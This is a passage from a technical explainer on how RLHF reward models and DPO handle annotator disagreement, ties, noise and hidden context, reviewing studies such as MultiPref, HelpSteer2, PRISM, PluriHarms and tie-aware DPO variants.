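Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context in real reward models. They used a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. To keep the prompts from revealing the criterion, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite one. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored a "jailbroken" reply, which complies with a harmful request, above a safe one for 52% of prompts. The rate was 4% after training on harmlessness labels and 25%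 after training on both. The labels conflicted because they were based on different criteria, not because of carelessness, but the combined model's training data did not show which criterion each label used.

### When the learned ranking is right

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and average utility rank options in the same order if the hidden context shifts each option's utility independently and with the same distribution, and if even a tiny advantage in average utility raises an option's win rate above 50%. An option with a higher average then beats one with a lower average more than half the time, and does at least as well against every other option as the lower-average option does. Independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance meet these conditions.

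Reward models can still rank replies correctly when people disagree. The ranking is correct if people's liking for each reply varies independently and equally widely. Tastes for bluntness and warmth are unlikely to be independent, since people who like one may well dislike the other. But the ranking can be correct even when these conditions don't hold. For example, if two equally large camps have opposing preferences of equal strength, the model correctly scores the replies as tied.

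Noise can make the ranking wrong even when everyone agrees. Suppose a long reply is worth 2 to everyone, and two short replies are worth 1.8 and 0. The long reply is harder to judge, so people's errors in judging it have a standard deviation of 4, compared with 0.5 for the short ones. The long reply beats the better short reply 52% of the time and the worse one 69% of the time. But the better short reply beats the worse one 99% of the time, which gives it a higher Borda count than the long reply. The reward model therefore ranks it above the long reply, even though everyone values the long reply most.

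### Why anonymous votes can't reveal average utility

A better training method could not solve the problem using the same votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which everyone values reply A at 0. In the first, half the people value reply B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so A is better on average. If people always pick what they prefer, the vote is 50–50 in both populations, and any method that picks a reply from the votes will be wrong about one of them.

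With logistic errors, these two populations would vote differently, because people with stronger preferences would make fewer errors. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that the average preference still can't be inferred from the votes in general. Its proof adds indifferent people. If everyone prefers A by 1, A gets 73% of the vote. If instead 1% prefer A by 100 and 99% are indifferent, the average preference is still 1, but A's share falls to about 50.5%.

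A population that prefers A on average can produce a vote arbitrarily close to 50–50 if the people who care are rare enough and their preferences are strong enough. The same is true of a population that prefers B, so no fixed number of anonymous votes can guarantee a better-than-chance ranking by average utility. The proof covers any rule under which the chance of picking a reply changes smoothly with the utility difference.

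This argument needs preferences of unlimited strength. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) limit utilities to between 0 and 1 and ask how much average utility can still be lost. In a version of their construction with β = 10, about 32% of users value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0. The other 68% value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. Every pair then splits 50–50, so all replies get the same score, even though A is worth 0.32 on average and each of the others 0.07.

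Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. When β is large and each user votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. RLHF without a KL penalty has a distortion of at least about β and at most about β²/4. If the model can move only a limited distance from its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when annotators mostly compare replies A and B with a third reply that the starting model hardly ever writes. The scores of A and B then mainly reflect how each did against that third reply, although the model effectively chooses only between A and B.

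Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit scores, achieves the minimum of about β/2. It trains a model whose replies would win at least half the votes against those of any other permitted model. These figures are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

### What a little annotator information buys

Developers can do better if they know which answers came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses two labels from each annotator to estimate how much preferences vary between people. If m is the average utility gap between A and B, and V is its variance across people, then

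P(A) ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Standard training ignores the term with V. Suppose half the users prefer A by 2 and half prefer B by 1, so the average is 0.5 in favour of A. A gets 57% of the vote, which standard training reads as a gap of 0.30. Solving the equation with the true variance, 2.25, gives 0.63, which is closer. The approximation gets worse as tastes diverge. If the first half preferred A by 3, the true average would be 1, but the corrected estimate would be about 1.40.

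When a vote is evenly split, asking each person about the same pair a second time can show that people are divided, but not which side cares more. If everyone's preferences were reversed, the vote would still be 50–50 and people would repeat their first answer just as often, but the other reply would have the higher average value.

Asking each person a third time can help. In the example with β = 10, the 32% who value A highly pick it almost every time, while the others pick it 27% of the time. If people are asked twice to choose between A and another reply, 37% pick A both times and 37% pick the other reply both times. If they are asked three times, 33% pick A every time but only 27% pick the other reply every time, because A's supporters choose more consistently.

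Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats are needed in general. Let Δ be the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. The obvious method estimates each user's utility gap, caps it at the largest possible value and averages the results. Capping introduces a bias, so the number of repeats must grow with 1/Δ². Better estimators need a number proportional to log(1/Δ), which is the best possible. Reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the requirement by 100 for the obvious method but only doubles it for the better ones. One method varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number per user and task on average.

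These results assume that β is known and that people answer independently each time. They also require a different kind of dataset from the usual ones. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user across all questions.

If a developer knows the types of user and can get a label from each type on every pair, they can calculate the average preference from the unanimous votes. For example, if one user prefers A by 2 and another prefers B by 1, they both pick A 23.7% of the time and both pick B 8.7% of the time. The ratio of these percentages is about 2.72, or e^1, where the exponent is the sum of their preferences for A (2 − 1). Dividing that sum by the number of users gives the correct average of 0.5.

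*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* turns this into a training method and tests it with simulated users who like long, short or medium-length texts. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9% of test cases, and DPO's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the method has to discard every pair on which the types disagree. The researchers prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that trains the language model directly and reliably finds the best policy must do the same. Agreement becomes rarer as the conflict gets stronger, and two users with opposite preferences of strength 10 would agree on about one pair in 11,000.

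### The case for the standard method

This extra data is unnecessary if people share the same preferences and their choices differ only because of logistic errors of equal precision. A 60% vote for A then means that βΔu is 0.41, which is the value the reward model learns. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best fit recovers the true choice probability for every pair that the data cover. The vote share then measures how strongly people prefer one reply, and reducing it to a majority label loses that information.

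The method is also efficient in these conditions. Because annotators are interchangeable, a developer doesn't need to record who answered or ask anyone twice, and can spend the whole budget on new pairs. Pukdee and colleagues find that learning is easier when score gaps are large and when comparisons link the replies well enough for information about one pair to help with others. Replies with a small gap are hard to rank correctly, but if people share the same underlying preferences, a 52% vote means that βΔu is only 0.08, so the wrong reply is only slightly worse for users unless β is very small.

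Shared biases can mislead a reward model even when people agree. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who fall back on defaults, such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers. Suppose A is better by 0.5, but B's familiar format adds 1 to its apparent value. The reward model then learns to score B 0.5 higher than A. If the bias adds a fixed amount to each reply's apparent value, Bradley–Terry scores can fit the votes perfectly, so the developer can't detect the bias from the quality of the fit.

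## What annotator studies find behind disagreement

How much harm a reward model does by treating all split votes alike depends on why annotators disagree. The reasons are hard to find in ordinary datasets, which contain only a few labels per pair. If three annotators each flip a coin, they will all pick the same reply for a quarter of the pairs on average, and four annotators will do so for an eighth. A unanimous vote from a few people therefore doesn't prove that any of them had a preference.

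A split vote doesn't prove that people want different things. Suppose everybody prefers the same reply in each pair but picks the other one by mistake 10% of the time. Four annotators will then disagree on 34% of pairs.

### How often annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of human judgments on chatbot replies. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the replies in each of about 10,000 pairs. They either reported a tie or said which reply was better and whether it was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both replies in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated equal scores as a tie, a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. HelpSteer2's main release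 omits the most disputed pairs and the individual scores, which the researchers released with the help of the dataset's creators.

A pair counts as "diverging" if annotators preferred different replies and at least one of those preferences was significant. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. One dissenter is enough, so a single mistake could account for some of these pairs. Mistakes are a less likely explanation when each reply had at least one annotator who found it significantly better. That happened in 74 of 500 MultiPref test pairs and 69 of 576 from HelpSteer2.

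### Plausible reasons for disagreement

The researchers read a sample of diverging pairs and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
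| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals in different styles | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply is 356 words long and the other is 53. In a HelpSteer2 example, the user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One reply describes the server's qualities, while the other starts to imitate its command line.

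Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and differing readings of the prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements. They attribute most disagreement to individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

The samples don't establish this. The necklace replies differ in length, and people might disagree about length, but the replies would look the same if the annotators didn't care about length and clicked at random. The researchers also sorted only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Many pairs with unanimous votes must differ in length or format too, and without sorting some of those, nobody can tell whether such differences are more common when people disagree.

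The categories also favour the conclusion. The one for errors covers mistakes in the replies, which annotators may miss or judge more or less harshly. None covers an annotator who clicked carelessly or had no preference, so a pair disputed for either reason would end up under length, format or something else visible in the text. Three of the researchers applied the categories fairly consistently to 50 new pairs from each dataset, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their agreement doesn't show that the categories describe what the annotators were thinking.

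Asking the same person twice would give better evidence, because persistent differences between people make two people disagree more often than one person disagrees with themselves. But the four labels on a MultiPref pair come from four different people, and Zhang and colleagues report no test in which anyone judged a pair twice. Their study therefore shows that annotators often disagree where differences in taste are plausible, but not how many would give the same answer if asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the same person rarely rates the same output again in the more widely used RLHF datasets either.

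### How reward models score disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, once with only the majority label for each pair and once with every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability, always at least 50%, that each model gave to the reply it scored higher.

| Kind of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
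|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference, no dissent | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Agreed tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Pairs that annotators agreed were ties got the lowest figures, so the scores partly reflect shared indifference. But pairs that annotators disagreed on got about the same figures as clear preferences. Training on all the labels made the models less confident about every kind of pair but did little to separate disputed pairs from clear ones.

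An even vote on a pair should lead to equal scores, but many diverging votes are uneven. A reward model also has to score a new pair using what it learned from other pairs. If longer replies usually win, it may score the longer one higher even in a pair where people disagree about length.

Chance could explain part of the result. If each annotator had a 75% chance of picking the better reply in every pair, four annotators would be unanimous on 32% of pairs and split on the rest, even though the pairs were all alike. A perfect reward model would give the better reply a 75% chance of being preferred in every pair. With only four labels, some "clear" and "diverging" pairs may differ only by luck.

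Luck can't be the whole explanation, because another kind of reward model, which predicts a spread of scores for each reply, identified diverging pairs better than chance. To test the standard models, Zhang and colleagues took a smaller gap in scores as a sign of disagreement. Given one diverging pair and one agreed pair, the standard models, including two strong public ones, picked out the diverging pair 40% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

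AI judges, language models that developers use in place of human raters, had a similar problem. One judge named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged, 73% of those where they clearly preferred one reply, and 43% of those where they agreed on a tie. When annotators disagreed over whether a reply that complied with a request was better than one that refused, the judge chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model that consistently refuses such requests would lose points for a policy that some annotators preferred.

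### Answers without a settled opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many annotators have a stable preference to report. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when asked for it. For example, people choose differently when the same treatment is described as "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality".

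The researchers sort annotators' answers into four categories:

- A non-attitude comes from someone with no opinion, and contains no information about their values.
- A constructed preference is one that the person puts together on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, as when someone misreads the scale.
- A genuine preference reflects what the person values, though it may not be fully settled.

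Ghafouri and colleagues' main check for non-attitudes is to repeat a question, and their check for constructed preferences is to reword it. Changing the order of the replies can reveal rushed answers, and comparing someone's answers on related items shows whether they take a coherent position. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on, but they object to treating that person like someone who has no opinion or who responds only to the wording.

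Their categories overlap with the causes of variation in choice models. A non-attitude is a form of noise, whereas a constructed preference could come from indecisiveness or fluctuating tastes. Someone who values both balance and directness but has no settled view of which matters more may rate a cautious reply highly one day and poorly the next. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model.

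### The same reply rated twice

In PRISM, no two people judge the same reply, but some participants happened to receive the same reply more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Of the 683 pairs they found, 136 (20%) were inconsistent.

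We can learn little from this rate about how people rate identical replies. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had the same prompt but only 65 had the same reply, and it isn't inconsistent to rate two different replies differently. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs with identical replies among all 683, so we don't know how often people actually contradicted themselves.

The researchers read the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the AI model were all the same. The ratings in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classed 25 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about burying a geocache. Another gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question, probably because they didn't read it properly the first time.

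These 44 pairs show that some people give very different ratings to the same text. The division into categories is weaker evidence. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but they had asked whether a preference about the content was plausible before choosing a category. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. They also can't estimate how common non-attitudes are, because someone with no opinion may give the same rating twice.

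A rating can also change while the preference stays the same. Someone who finds two greetings equally good has no obvious reason to rate both 50 rather than 100, and may use the scale differently on different days. Asking which greeting is better, with a tie option, would avoid this problem.

### Wording and harm ratings

In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. No one rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests. An annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases, or 36%.

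But four of the seven pairs contained requests that the researchers thought should get different ratings. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator rated the more harmful request higher by more than 15 points, as the researchers expected. The better evidence comes from the three pairs they judged equivalent, where 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The averages help show what kind of variation this was. In one pair, two people interested in security ask how to find weaknesses in an app. The average ratings were 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. Their differences must have largely cancelled out, as they would if people's ratings were unstable. In another pair, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, the average fell from 80 to 65 when the wording changed. Random errors that average zero wouldn't cause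 such a shift. Either the wording influenced people, or they saw a real difference between requests that the researcher who compared them thought were equivalent.

### Does filtering find the unreliable annotators?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent PluriHarms annotators changes the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and shifts ratings by about 13 points. Both figures depend on a different measure of inconsistency.

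The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings picked at random. A low ratio means that the annotator rates requests on that theme similarly.

This ratio measures how much an annotator's scores vary across different requests, not how often the annotator changes their mind about the same one. Suppose one annotator scores five privacy requests at 100 each, while another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some are much worse than others. The first has a ratio of zero and counts as perfectly consistent. The second looks inconsistent but may be judging more carefully.

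The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average than those from the half with higher ratios. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency. The gap may partly be an effect of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything on a theme close to 100 has little room for variation. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the high-ratio half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

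To get majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and counted it as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with using everyone, using only low-ratio annotators changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only high-ratio annotators changed it on 11. The paper doesn't show how the 18.6% follows from these counts. Such changes would be expected if the two groups had different but stable standards, and filtering would then choose the stricter standard without removing any noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on their measures would improve a reward model.

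### What filtering does to indifferent people

A filter based on repeated comparisons has a different weakness, because it can mistake indifference for a lack of opinion. The formal version of the framework has no separate category for indifference. A person prefers one reply, prefers the other or has no genuine preference. An annotator who repeats their earlier choice only about half the time is "likely producing non-attitudes", but someone who considered each pair carefully and found the replies equally good would also repeat their choice only about half the time.

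The problem remains when people are indifferent only some of the time. Suppose one annotator has firm preferences on 60% of pairs and flips a coin on the rest. Shown each pair twice, this annotator gives the same answer 80% of the time. Another annotator has a preference on every pair but answers at random 22% of the time, and is also consistent on about 80% of pairs. A filter based on consistency would treat them alike, although only the second makes mistakes.

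Removing indifferent people makes preferences look stronger than they are. In the earlier population, 40% always pick A and 60% are indifferent and flip a coin, so A gets 70% of the vote. If a developer asks everyone twice and drops those who switch, half of the indifferent people are removed. A's share rises to 79%, and the score gap that a Bradley–Terry model learns rises from 0.85 to 1.30, though nobody likes A any more than before. The filtered data still favour the right option. In the neighbours' vote on planting trees or building a playground, ignoring the two indifferent neighbours would even have given the best result. But the exaggeration does harm if training gives up something users care about to gain an overstated advantage on this pair.

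In principle, a tie option would let indifferent people answer consistently. But in the line-length experiment, people who reported a tie hardly ever did so all five times, so a strict consistency filter could still remove them.

The spread measure used for PluriHarms has the opposite effect. Someone who thinks every request on a theme is equally harmful gets the best possible score.

Screening annotators in advance doesn't look promising, because age, education, politics and other traits explained very little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but that number is only enough to identify very unreliable annotators. An annotator who repeats their answer on 16 of 20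 pairs could have a true consistency rate from about 60% to over 90%.

### Several acceptable replies

Annotators may also disagree about which reply is best while finding several good enough. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with 20 people in Malaysia and 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three AI replies as acceptable or not and gave a short reason.

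For 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Keeping only the most supported reply to each of these prompts would discard another that a majority accepted. The researchers call such support "hidden consensus" and argue that it often reflects different cultural or historical points of view. For example, they note that 1957 and 1963 can both be reasonable answers to when Malaysia became independent, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

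The 79% figure alone can't show that participants shared such points of view. They accepted 625 of 963 replies, or 65%. If they had accepted each reply independently at random with that probability, a majority would have accepted a given reply 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such replies. The result is similar when all three participants must accept a reply. Several replies met this stricter standard for 21% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

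The written reasons are better evidence that people had something in mind. When a prompt asked about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a reply with practical advice. Two also accepted a reply that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and the reasons mentioned that balance. But people can write sensible reasons for a view they have only just formed, and Chua and colleagues don't report asking anyone the same question twice.

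A person can accept two replies and still clearly prefer one, just as a Chatbot Arena voter can choose "both are bad" and still have a preference. Participants accepted more than one reply in 225 of 321 cases, but nobody asked them which they preferred. Their standards also varied, from an average of 1.33 accepted replies per prompt for the most demanding participant to 2.69 for the most generous.

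The study's criticism applies most directly to developers who keep only one winner per prompt. A reward model can give several replies high scores, so it can still learn that more than one reply is good if the training data include that information.

### Experts with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including potential harm, empathy and whether the reply made the AI's limits clear.

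Raters agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors. It was 0.27 for all ratings together, so about 73% of the variation came from the raters and error. They disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

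Much of the disagreement was systematic. On the factor about the AI's limits, Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Rater A mostly gave scores between 3 and 5. Someone scoring at random wouldn't produce Rater C's pattern. In interviews, Rater C said a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A thought it was enough for the reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

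Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a clash between coherent clinical philosophies. Their interviews support that view better than their agreement figures do, because the intraclass correlation they used also counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. A psychiatrist who always scored one point lower than another would rank the replies in the same order, so a reward model trained on their comparisons would receive the same preferences from both.

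C's scores on the AI's limits also look more like indifference than opposition. C gave both replies a 2 in about 85% of random pairs, so C might report a tie for most pairs if asked to compare them directly on this factor. If C had to choose, those ties would become apparent preferences, some of which would contradict A's.

The two psychiatrists may also have been answering different questions. C was judging whether a reply contained an explicit disclaimer, while A was judging whether the reply was appropriate without one. They might disagree about what an AI should say to a distressed user, or they might have read the factor's name differently. Asking separately whether a disclaimer is present and whether one is needed would help show which explanation is right.

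Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study can't measure how often they would contradict themselves. C's steady scores on one factor mean C probably applied a stable standard there, but scores on the other factors could contain a lot of ordinary noise. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin, and keeping ratings from different approaches separate. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 would give the reply a 3, which neither psychiatrist chose.

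## Training methods that use ties, distributions or annotator types

A standard reward model gives each reply a single score, which hides disagreement, much as averaging the psychiatrists' ratings does. Researchers have tried adding a tie outcome, giving each reply a spread of scores, or modelling separate types of annotator. Another method, the sign estimator, keeps the single score but changes how training uses the votes.

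| Method | What it can represent | What it still merges | Extra data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie outcome | Ties, as distinct from wins and losses | Noise with persistent disagreement, and indifference with other reasons for a tie | Tie labels |
| Spread of scores | How much judgments of a reply vary | Noise with persistent disagreement | None |
| Annotator types | Persistent disagreement between types | Indifference with carelessness | Several labels per person, or choices among three replies |
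| Sign estimator | The direction of the average preference | Every cause of an even split | None |

### Two formulas for ties

In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold to the Bradley–Terry model, so that people report a tie when the difference they perceive is too small. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use this model and a later one by Roger Davidson. If d is the score gap r(A) − r(B), the Rao–Kupper probabilities are

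P(A beats B) = σ(d − ln ν)

P(B beats A) = σ(−d − ln ν)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) · σ(d − ln ν) · σ(−d − ln ν).

This is the threshold model that fitted the line-length experiment, but with logistic instead of normal noise and a threshold of ln ν. When ν = 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. When ν = 2, equal scores make a win, a tie and a loss equally likely, and a score gap of 2 gives 79% wins, 15% ties and 6% losses.

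Davidson wanted ties to leave the odds between the two replies unchanged, so that A still beats B e^d times as often as B beats A. That leads to

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν · e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν · e^(−d/2) / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν · e^(−d/2)).

Here ν is on a different scale, and ν = 0 gives Bradley–Terry. With ν = 0.5, a third of votes are again ties when the scores are equal, but ties become rarer more slowly as the gap grows. A gap of 2 gives 67% wins, 24% ties and 9% losses.

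The choice of formula affects the result when a developer gets rid of ties and fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The table uses the same values of ν and a true gap of 2.

| What the developer does with ties | Learned gap if Rao–Kupper is right | Learned gap if Davidson is right |
|---|---|---|
| Discards them | 2.52 | 2.00 |
| Turns them into choices by coin flip | 1.83 | 1.31 |

Discarding ties doesn't distort the estimated preferences if Davidson's model is right, but exaggerates them if Rao and Kupper's is. Forcing a choice understates preferences under both models, at least if people with no preference choose at random.

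*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that, under the Rao–Kupper model, forced choices make the reward gap look smaller than it is, by at most ln((1 + ν²) / 2ν). This limit is 0.22 for ν = 2 and 0.96 for ν = 5. With ν = 5, a true gap of 1 looks like 0.58. The paper also proposes a correction for datasets without ties, which estimates the shrinkage for each pair during training and removes it.

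They tested the correction on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. A very small language model trained with ordinary DPO ranked 53% of test pairs correctly, and the correction raised this to 60% when ν was 5. In a test with a larger model, two AI judges preferred the corrected version's replies in 56% and 54% of the comparisons where they named a winner. Accuracy depends only on which reply has the higher score, and the shrinkage never changes that, so the improvement probably comes from some other effect of the correction on training rather than from a better measure of preference strength.

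### DPO with ties

DPO calculates the score gap from the language model itself:

d = λ · ln(new odds / starting odds),

where the odds are those of writing A instead of B. Chen and colleagues put this gap into each of the two tie formulas. A pair with a winner then pushes the gap up, while a tied pair pulls it towards zero and so keeps the odds where they started.

They tested this on translation from Chinese and French into English, and on summaries of online posts. For each source sentence, a language model wrote 32 translations and an automatic metric scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For the summaries, they trained a model with DPO and, for each post, treated the pair with the smallest score gap as tied.

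Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring reply labeled as the winner, made the translations and summaries worse. The tie-aware versions avoided this decline and performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying closer to the starting model.

Tie-aware training also made ties easier to recognize. The researchers used the trained models' score gaps to sort new translation pairs, half of them tied, into ties and clear preferences. The table gives their results for λ = 0.1 with the Rao–Kupper formula.

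| Training | Clear pairs sorted correctly | Tied pairs sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72% | 62% |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 75% | 72% |

Ordinary DPO, trained without ties, predicted a near-certain winner for most tied pairs. But all of these ties came from an automatic score, not from people. The test shows that a model can learn which translations have similar scores, but not that it can predict when a person would be indifferent.

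### TODO and the effect of a margin

Guo, Yin and colleagues (*TODO*, 2025) also put the Rao–Kupper formula into DPO. They set its threshold to 0.5, which implies that about a quarter of votes between equally good replies will be ties. Their main training sets each had 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores the replies. They counted equal scores as ties and varied the share of tied pairs from 0 to 30%.

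They then scored the trained models on MT Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4. These are the scores for Mistral-7B, an open language model.

| Share of tied pairs | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 |

TODO did better than DPO at every share of ties, but its lead was largest with no ties, and its score fell as the share rose. When a dataset has no ties, the only difference between the two methods is that TODO subtracts 0.5 from the score gap, so the winner has to lead by more. The improvement without ties must therefore come from this margin, not from information about indifference. Ties seemed more useful for Llama 3, another open model. TODO scored highest with 20% ties, at 6.91, compared with 6.74 without any.

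Guo and colleagues also used human votes from Chatbot Arena, which are better evidence. When 17% of the training pairs were ties, TODO correctly predicted 78.5% of the test preferences, up from 76.8% without ties, while DPO's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. The differences are small but in the direction one would expect if human ties contain useful information.

Liu and colleagues lacked human labels for ties, so they had two language models label the ties in HH-RLHF. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labelled 847 as ties and the other 3,553. Their tie-aware version of DPO beat ordinary DPO by more as the share of ties in the training sample rose, and by the most when every pair was a tie. The result for all ties is weak evidence, because ordinary DPO was then learning from winners that the labeller considered no better than the losers.

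### What a tie formula can't separate

All three studies use a single ν for every person and prompt, so the chance of a tie depends only on how close the scores are. Evidence from line judgments and Chatbot Arena suggests that thresholds differ between people and that some kinds of question produce more ties. A developer could instead let ν vary with the annotator or the prompt.

A tie formula doesn't separate indifference from persistent disagreement either. Suppose everyone reports a tie on one pair of replies, while another pair splits people into two equal, firm camps that never report a tie. The opposing votes on the second pair cancel out, so the model gives both pairs a score gap of zero. With ν = 2, it predicts that one third of people will report a tie on each pair, although the true rates are 100% and 0%.

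The difference is visible in the data, and a developer would notice it by comparing the actual tie rates with the predicted ones. But training only adjusts the scores, so it can't record the difference. It also treats a tie the same whether the person finds the replies equally good or can't compare them.

### Scores with a spread

The method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler of its two versions, a reply has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and

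P(A beats B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

One version learns a mean and standard deviation for each option's score. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's, A wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% of the time when both are 2. The other version lists evenly spaced scores and learns a probability for each. Both versions can learn from ordinary comparisons by making the observed choices as likely as possible.

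This is Thurstone's model with a different spread for each item, so it can represent some cases that mislead a standard reward model. One is the long reply that everybody valued most but found hard to judge, which a standard model scored below a short reply that was easier to judge. A model with a mean and a spread for each reply can fit the same votes and still rank the long reply first.

The number r² summarizes the results for a whole dataset. It is the variance of the replies' mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a reply. A value of 1 means that differences between replies account for all the variation in scores, and lower values mean that more of the variation comes from factors missing from the model's input.

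They applied this to the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF, again without telling the model which criterion each label used.

| Training data | r², mean and spread | r², list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions correctly gave the combined data the lowest r². But a value of 0.53 came from data with mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other. An r² is therefore useful for comparing datasets under the same model, but no fixed value shows that the criteria are mixed.

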